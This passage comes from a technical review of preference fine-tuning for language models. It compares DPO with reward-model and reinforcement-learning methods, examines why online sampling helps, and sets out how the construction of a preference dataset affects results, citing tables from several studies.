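| DPO | 15.1% (12.5%) | 18.2% (15.5%) |
| d-DPO | 16.6% (12.3%) | 17.3% (14.5%) |
| DP3O | 17.6% (13.1%) | 19.3% (15.3%) |

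Zhang and colleagues claim that DP3O leads the strongest baseline by 2.5 points on Mistral 7B, but that is its lead over DPO, and its lead over d-DPO is 1.0. On Llama 3 8B, DP3O leads DPO by 1.1 points with the length correction and trails it slightly without it. Most of these leads could be due to chance, given the standard error of a single policy's score on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues took baseline figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods, and they left out losses that average over length, such as SimPO, which scored higher on a similar Mistral model in other studies.

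In each of these experiments, the preference model started from the same model as the policy. This isolates the effect of the output layer but does not test whether a reward model larger than the policy would help.

### How explicit and implicit rewards generalise

A reward that fits the recorded pairs well may still misjudge other responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues or votes from Chatbot Arena, using three models with two or seven billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward ranked a held-out pair correctly. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments on pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on pairs from five other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average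 and 7 points lower at worst.

Gemma 2B trained on Anthropic's dialogues is a clear case of the explicit reward model generalizing better than the implicit reward. Both ranked 70.8% of held-out dialogue pairs correctly, but on the other datasets the explicit model scored 64.1% and the implicit reward 59.7%. There were exceptions, though. After training on Arena votes, the implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and the explicit model scored 56.3%.

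The weaker implicit reward also produced a weaker policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, starting from a DPO policy with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward model ranked new responses, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward ranked them. The prompts in those rounds differed from those in the preference data, so generalisation mattered more than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

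Razin and colleagues show that a policy's implicit reward can rank correct answers above wrong ones even if the policy almost never writes a correct answer. Writing a good response can be harder than recognising one, but this therefore does not explain the difference in ranking accuracy. To put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a reward of $\delta$, a policy needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if correct answers started with a total probability of one in a trillion, they would still almost never appear.

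They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model distinguished correct routes from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the same Pythia model never produced a correct route.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of responses. Let $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h$ be the hidden states at the end of a chosen response, a rejected response and a new one. If only the output layer is trainable, a training step changes the explicit reward of the new response in proportion to $\langle h,\,h_w-h_l\rangle$. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so the explicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too. The implicit reward depends on the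 particular tokens. If the chosen response starts with "Certainly" and the paraphrase with "Of course", making "Certainly" more likely can make "Of course" less likely and so lower the paraphrase's implicit reward.

In a small experiment, four models were trained on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested on paraphrases. The explicit rewards ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only 2% correctly. The gap was smaller for six models with one to eight billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback.

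| Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward was almost ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not explain why. Explicit reward models therefore generalise better to new wording, but not to everything. Wording is mostly what changes when a reward model scores fresh answers to familiar kinds of prompts.

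The two studies disagree about UltraFeedback's test pairs, where Lin and colleagues found differences of at most about three points. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward on that dataset, which may have narrowed the gap. An implicit reward also scores below explicit ones on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, where the Tülu 3 DPO model averages 55.4% and four explicit reward models of similar size average between 61.9% and 70.0%. But these models were trained on different data, so the gap is not evidence about the reward's form.

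### Direct methods against reinforcement learning at seven billion parameters

Better ranking of responses does not guarantee a better policy. In *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), direct and reward-model-based training performed about equally well. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogues and on UltraFeedback, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The last four baselines in the table are reinforcement-learning algorithms that sample new responses and train against a fitted reward model.

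| Method | Win rate, Anthropic's dialogues | Skywork reward, Anthropic's dialogues | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.4% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 6.7 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 9.0 | 68.5% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 | 77.9% |

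Neither route has a consistent lead in win rate, even though the reinforcement-learning methods also had the advantage of new responses. The result depends on the judge, however. Skywork, a reward model from outside the experiment, scored all four reinforcement-learning policies above DPO and SimPO, and about level with IPO. The team also compared DPO with GRPO at similar KL divergences from the starting model. DPO had the higher win rate when both policies were close to the starting model. At larger divergences, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, while GRPO's kept rising over the range tested.

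Ultra-DPO, the team's own method, adds new responses to DPO and scores them with the policy's implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. It beat online DPO with a fitted reward model by about 6 points on the dialogues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the implicit reward was worse than a fitted reward model at scoring new responses. One difference is that Ultra-DPO keeps training on the recorded pairs throughout, which may correct some of the implicit reward's errors.

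## Sampling new responses without collecting new feedback

Policies that generate new responses during training usually reach higher win rates than policies trained only on recorded responses, even when no person judges the new ones. A reward model fitted to the original preference pairs scores them instead. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about the raters that wasn't already in the pairs.

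*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relates the puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can't create information about its source. The reward model's scores and the reference policy's probabilities already determine the best policy, so with unlimited computing power a developer could calculate it without sampling any responses.

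### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, going through a reward model makes no difference. Their simplest version leaves out the reference policy, sets $\beta$ to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, the entropy $H(\pi)$. The crucial assumption is that the reward models and the policies can express the same reward functions, where a policy's reward for a response is its log-probability. Fitting a reward model and training the policy directly then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they arrive at the same one, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement-learning stage maximises

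$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

This is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

The proof also assumes that each loss has only one minimum and that training finds it exactly. With a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the policies that minimise the direct losses over all possible policies. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for unlimited data, but this theorem holds for any number of pairs and any coverage.

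The assumption of a single minimum fails when the pairs leave out some response C, because many reward functions then fit the pairs equally well. In that case, the theorem shows only that both routes have the same set of possible solutions, and they can still reach different ones. For example, a reward model might give C a low score because C resembles a rejected response, while direct training might accidentally make C more likely. A policy that samples C during training and receives the low score would learn to avoid it, although no rater judged it. The low score is a guess based on resemblance, but such guesses are often right.

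New responses can't help without some score to tell them apart. Swamy and colleagues show this for SPIN, a method that treats human demonstrations as chosen responses and the policy's own samples as rejected ones. In a version with a linear loss, the average update is identical to ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The effect of pushing down the policy's own samples averages to zero, because the policy produces each response in proportion to its probability and the probabilities must still add up to one.

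### The first controlled comparison

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues measured the gap on four datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the true judge and relabelled every pair. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For online training, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to pick the better of two new responses from the current policy.

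The smaller preference model and the policies all had 770 million parameters. The online and offline policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained with IPO's squared loss. The offline policies had more accurate labels, which came from the true judge. The team also tuned them more, trying three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, but for the online policies it used a single setting that earlier work had tuned on the summaries.

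The team measured win rates on 2,048 prompts against a strong reference policy trained online with the true judge's verdicts. They plotted these win rates against each policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Under both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on the summaries and the helpfulness dialogues than on the other two datasets.

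### What the gap does not come from

Online training exposes the policy to a wider range of responses, so Tang and colleagues first tested whether this coverage explains why it outperforms offline training. They saved every response and label from an online run. Training on this record in its original order would repeat the online run, so they shuffled it before training new policies. Despite having the same data, these policies did little better than ordinary offline policies on most datasets, though they came close to the online policy on the Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

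The shuffled record is also evidence against the explanation that better labels from the preference model cause most of the gap. Its labels came from the same preference model as those in the online run, yet most of the gap remained. At least with this loss, a policy seems to benefit from training on responses it is currently likely to write.

Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online policies either. The team generated new pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the true judge label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs were only slightly better than the starting model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy that beats the one that generated the data, but the proof assumes that the data cover every possible response. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better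 than pairs from two later policies, even though their average quality was presumably lower.

Tang and colleagues then measured how accurately each model ranks pairs. The preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The online policies ranked fewer than half correctly, yet they wrote the best responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues also found. A more accurate preference model may still help, since it has a different role in online training, and the DP3O experiments found such a benefit even with fixed responses.

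These results depend partly on the loss. With a loss that fine-tunes on the better response of each pair, online training still led on two of three datasets. But shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the gap. On the Arena data, offline training did as well as online training or slightly better.

Larger policies reduced the gap without removing it. The team also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, using the same small preference model. As the policies grew, training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training on two of three datasets, while the gap for ordinary offline data shrank more slowly. All of these were T5 models, an older family, and even the largest is small by current standards.

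### The gap with well-tuned DPO

Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same pairs, and the reward model had only one extra layer. This setup is close to the conditions under which their theorem predicts no gap.

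Their "online" DPO samples only once, so it is one round of iterative training. The starting policy generates 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. It uses the same loss, learning rate and number of training steps as offline DPO. They also tuned offline DPO extensively, and its win rates were well above those in earlier papers.

With GPT-4o as judge on 600 prompts, online DPO still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether both used all the preference data or only part of it. When applied to a policy already trained with offline DPO, it improved the policy more than a second pass over the recorded pairs did. To check that the policies were not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, the team calculated how well they satisfied the training objective, and online DPO did better there too.

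These results cast doubt on several explanations. Swamy and colleagues accept that offline methods restrain the policy poorly on responses outside the data, but don't think this fully explains the gap. Both of their methods used the same form of penalty, HyPO's extra KL penalty does not fully close the gap, and SimPO performs well without a reference policy.

Extra samples could also make the best policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. The team tested this by sampling summaries for additional posts, which nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate.

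Another experiment tested whether reward models are simply better at learning from varied data, since the recorded summaries came from many different policies. It used a narrower dataset in which the starting model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had trained on these pairs.

However, when online DPO began from the starting model, it only matched offline DPO on this dataset, so the first round of sampling gave no advantage once offline DPO also had the starting model's own summaries. This suggests that online DPO's advantage in the main experiment came partly from using such summaries. GPT-4o both supplied the labels for offline DPO and judged the results, which may have biased the comparison.

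The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model with a single output predicted held-out preferences better than a sum of token log-probabilities, which did better than DPO's implicit reward. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. Because the reward model was already better on familiar data, the researchers looked for a reason it should be easier to learn.

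### Recognising a good response and writing one

Sampling new responses may help even without new feedback because recognising a good response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, checking a finished route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A developer may therefore need fewer examples to train a model to judge responses than to train one to write them.

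Shi and colleagues' example of openings and endings showed the same difference between a reward model and a policy that writes one token at a time. In the version without a reference policy, the best policy chooses each next token according to

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y'\text{ beginning with }y_{\le t}}\exp\big(r(x,y')\big)$$

The sum runs over every way of finishing the response, whereas the reward model scores only the finished text.

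Swamy and colleagues propose that fitting a reward model tends to find a simple one, so reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training has to search among all policies. They prove that if the reward models are restricted to a simple set, RLHF finds the same policy as direct training restricted to policies that are best for some reward in that set. The proof assumes the policy class can represent the best policy exactly. Nobody knows a practical way to restrict direct training this way, so on their account RLHF is a convenient way to impose the restriction.

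The account makes a prediction that they could test. If judging is as hard as writing, online training should lose its advantage. They tried two such tasks:

- Summaries of at most two words, where the policy hardly has to plan ahead. Starting from an offline DPO policy, online DPO added about one percentage point at most.
- Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a little.

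Both results fit the prediction, but each has a simpler explanation. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so many of the 25 two-word summaries of a post were probably identical, which would leave the reward model little to choose between. ROUGE-L depends on a text that the reward model is not given, so the model's scores for new summaries may just have been poor, and any account of online training predicts no gain from a bad reward model.

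Other evidence is more favourable. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple. But the theory predicts that the gap will disappear with enough preference data, and it showed no sign of shrinking with the amounts the team tried. Swamy and colleagues reasonably describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. It explains why a separate reward model helps, but not why shuffling the online data made Tang and colleagues' policies worse.

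### How quickly a reward model finds the best response

Statistical theory gives some support to the idea that a reward model can be useful before there are enough data to determine a whole policy. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) measures the reward lost by taking the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest instead of the best one. With $n$ comparisons of the reference policy's responses, the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $e^{-cn}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Earlier guarantees bound the whole policy's shortfall on the regularised objective, and those bounds shrink only like $1/n$. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times as many comparisons at the $1/n$ rate, but only a fixed number of extra comparisons, about $2.3/c$, at the exponential rate.

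For online training, Kang proves that the total loss over all rounds stays below a fixed limit, while the earlier guarantee for the whole policy grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The procedure collects a new preference judgement in every round, so this result can't explain gains from fixed feedback. It also doesn't show an advantage over offline training, because losses that shrink exponentially add up to a finite total anyway.

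The conditions are strict. The set of candidate reward functions must contain the true one, and every candidate must score one response above all others by at least a fixed margin. Real rewards are unlikely to have such a margin, because language models give some probability to every string of tokens, including copies of the best response that differ only by a moved comma.

### PPO against DPO

Developers usually choose between offline DPO and PPO, which differ in both their loss and the responses they train on. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) try to explain why DPO led academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions PPO can't find.

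DPO has these additional solutions because the recorded pairs don't cover every response. The solutions fit the pairs but can favour responses that nobody judged. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unjudged responses, but the KL penalty on the policy's own responses kept PPO from exploiting those errors.

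Xu and colleagues found three changes that made PPO work much better: rescaling the advantages in each batch, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming. The moving reference policy also lets PPO move further from its starting point than DPO can with a fixed one. On CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% when it could submit ten of 1,000 sampled programs, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. This shows that PPO can work well at that size, but not that it beats DPO there. Programs can also be tested automatically, which provides feedback that no fixed set of preference pairs contains.

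Other teams have reached different results. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO in 2023, and He and colleagues found little difference in win rate in 2026. The results seem to depend heavily on how well each team tuned PPO, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of sampling than experiments that keep the loss the same.

### How often the responses need updating

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and changed only how often they updated the model that generates the training responses. In offline training, the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, generates all of them. In fully online training, the current policy generates them at every step. In semi-online training, the paper's term for the middle ground, a copy of the policy generates the responses and is updated every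 few steps.

The chat experiments used 1,000 real user prompts, and the same outside reward model picked the best and worst responses in every version. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table also includes GRPO, which was fully online.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
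| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8% | – |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% | 58.1% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on mathematics. Both used the same source of scores, so a better judge can't explain the difference. The offline version also trained on the starting model's own responses, but the online policy gained from new scores on the responses it wrote as it changed. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such samples have no value of their own. They add no information about the raters, but they let the policy learn more of what the reward model already contains.

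Occasional updates achieved most of the gain. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps was as good as updating every step. Updating every 10 steps was almost as good on AlpacaEval 2, but it achieved only about 40% of the gain on Arena-Hard, where updating every 5 steps achieved 95%. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online training as similar, which slightly overstates how well the 10-step version did. Fewer updates make training more efficient, because the responses for all the steps between two updates can be generated in parallel.

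The chat results probably overstate the benefit of online and semi-online training, because the reward model favoured long answers and responses tended to grow longer during that training. The team chose among saved versions of the model using a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, but neither adjustment removes the bias completely. In the mathematics experiments, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied in the online and semi-online runs, and attempts to prevent this had mixed success.

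### When new responses add little

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) argues that sampling helps most when the responses the reward model scores highest lie outside the range of the recorded ones. When the data already contain such responses, offline training can learn to produce them, and sampling has only a small advantage. This might explain why fine-tuning on the winning responses was enough to match online training on the Arena data in Tang and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

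Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on its own responses, scored by a reward model trained on English preferences. The model averaged 65.0 on seven Danish benchmark tasks before this training. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score and varied more. Zhang et al. suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases because the policy kept adapting to its scores, whereas offline training used the scores only once.

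That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the offline version chose its pairs from 64 responses per prompt and the online version from 16. The results are scores on tasks such as reading comprehension and knowledge of idioms, not win rates. A difference of half a point in one language is also small, and the team calls the finding suggestive. It is most relevant to developers whose reward model comes from a different language or domain than their prompts.

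Changing the loss may also make it possible to get the benefits of online training from fixed responses. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that online methods work well because their samples and their clipping of probability ratios resemble the way people perceive probabilities. They modified existing losses to imitate this perception on any data. Models trained with these losses on fixed responses from other sources matched their online counterparts, whether or not the tasks had checkable answers, and training was up to six times faster.

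## Which preference datasets work best

A developer who can't add responses or judgements during training can still decide beforehand how the responses are written, paired and labelled, and how many pairs to keep. In one experiment, changing only the chosen responses moved the win rate by almost 11 points, more than the gap between the best and worst loss functions that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared on Arena-Hard.

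### The model's own responses or other models' responses

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's own responses with training on the responses in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. A preference model called PairRM labelled the response pairs in both datasets. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 before training, and the points gained or lost in each round.

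| Model | Before training | Round 1, UltraFeedback | Round 1, own responses | Round 2 after UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback again | Round 2 after UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

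Sun and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes responses the judge prefers, so it learns more from varied responses by other models. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs, including pairs of its own responses. On this account, Llama 3 starts in the second stage, Zephyr reaches it after one round on UltraFeedback, and the two smaller models stay in the first.

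To separate diversity from quality, one experiment trained Zephyr on Llama 3's responses to the same prompts. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training on them at the start raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on them raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more training on UltraFeedback. This reversal is consistent with diversity mattering more in the first stage and quality mattering more in the second, but diversity may not be the cause. The models behind UltraFeedback differ widely in ability, so its pairs probably also have larger quality gaps.

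The method for locating the boundary starts from a hypothetical ideal distribution, in which one response is more probable than another whenever the judge prefers it. The better data source is the one whose own probabilities match the judge's preferences more often. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's responses. A source's probabilities then match the judge's preference exactly when its response wins, so the method only has to count wins. For each prompt, PairRM makes four comparisons by pairing each of two responses from the model with each of two from the dataset. If the model's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the developer trains on them, and otherwise on the dataset.

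The boundary score is the model's win rate against the dataset's responses. Llama 3 scored 62% at the start. Zephyr scored 40%, then 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, while Phi-2 stayed near 25%. The score depends on the dataset and the judge, so the same model can be in different stages for different datasets.

The rule is easy to apply and mostly worked, with some exceptions. Zephyr scored 58% after a round on its own responses, but UltraFeedback then improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for another round on its own responses. Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in the second round when the team followed the rule but used the SLiC loss instead of DPO. The Phi-2 and Qwen results also support the rule only weakly, because their win rates differ by just a few points.

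### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen responses matter most. Suppose the dataset draws its chosen and rejected responses independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

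This holds even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the formula treats the two distributions alike, so halving a response's frequency among the rejected responses has the same effect as doubling it among the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues reply that changes to the rejected responses matter little if they affect only responses that almost never appear among the chosen ones. Experiments are needed to show whether real datasets meet this condition.

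The experiments started from the fine-tuned model behind Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and used five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the five from best to worst. The last column gives the language model's average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average of four other benchmarks |
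|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, while making the rejected response worse raised it by only 2.9. On the other benchmarks, the gains were nearly the same, at 2.9 and 2.1 points. The claim that the chosen response's quality matters much more than the rejected one's therefore depends heavily on AlpacaEval.

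A second test separately varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap in score between chosen and rejected responses. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the chosen responses' scores by 2.2 points increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. The rejected responses also had to improve by about as much to keep the gap constant, so they may explain part of the gain. With the better chosen responses held fixed, narrowing the gap from 3.5 to 1.9 points lowered the win rate only from 33.0% to 31.6%.

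Much of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses reached 35.8%, almost as high as DPO on its best dataset, but averaged only 68.1 on the other benchmarks.

Pan and colleagues also mixed in some of the model's own responses as rejected ones. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the chosen responses were of the highest quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

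### The gap between the two responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, find that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct originally averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the remaining chosen responses lowered that average to 56.1, while running DPO on the same pairs instead raised it slightly, to 64.5.

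In a simpler experiment, DPO taught a model to add more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes about 6 sections with bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with 3 sections lowered the number to 4.4. DPO with 3-section answers preferred to 2-section answers raised it to 81, and almost every word became a heading.

The formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain this. With $\beta=0.1$, it raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency to the tenth power. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its weight relative to the reference policy by about 1,000. They say it would be unreasonable to expect a policy to do much better than its chosen responses, but their example uses $\beta=1$, which does not amplify the ratio.

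Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier, the student, which learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Subtracting the weaker teacher's influence from the stronger one's leaves a direction that points partly towards the right answer, even if both teachers are poor. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so a student that is right 70% of the time can improve by preferring the labels of a teacher that is right 60% of the time to those of one that is right 53%. Training has to stop before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors.

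They then applied the idea to the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. For every prompt, Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B the rejected one, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the models trained on the two datasets scored 36.1 and 32.8, respectively.

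Seven Qwen2.5 models were enough to build 21 such datasets, one for each pair of models. The student's performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student's own, with little gain after that. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 14- or 32-billion one made the student worse. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the student's, and training lowered the probability of both. Tang and colleagues similarly found that pairs from two strong policies barely improved an offline policy.

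### Why the two studies disagree

Pan and colleagues recommend better chosen responses, while Geng and colleagues recommend a sufficient quality gap between chosen and rejected responses and find that improving the chosen ones soon stops helping. Both used DPO on the same starting model, so the model can't explain the disagreement, but they evaluated the results differently. Pan and colleagues emphasise AlpacaEval, where the quality of chosen responses had its largest effect, and Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code.

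The two studies also vary their data differently. Pan and colleagues pick the best of several responses to each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues change which model writes all of them. The gap scales aren't comparable, so even the smallest gap that Pan and colleagues tested may lie beyond the point where Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off. The results are compatible if a dataset first needs a clear gap, and improving the chosen responses after that mainly improves the style and content that AlpacaEval's judge scores highly.

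### Pairs that reveal their authors

A dataset with one model writing every chosen response and another writing every rejected response has a weakness. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the policy can learn to tell the two authors apart without learning anything about quality. If the authors use some feature in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

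$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, gives the right answer for 75% of pairs. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this clue. When the responses come from many authors, the same feature appears sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side.

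The team took the prompts of an existing dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and had pairs of models answer them again. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on datasets that each came from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.1 on average. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did better with the original data.

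Length was an obvious clue in some of the new datasets. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no length bias, but training on them still worked poorly. Given only the formatting of mathematics answers, a classifier could tell the two models apart well for one pair and perfectly for another.

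Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores, again without using a judge. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, but did not rise for Mistral 7B. These gains were still well below those from the original data, so the diversity of the models that wrote the responses is at most part of the explanation.

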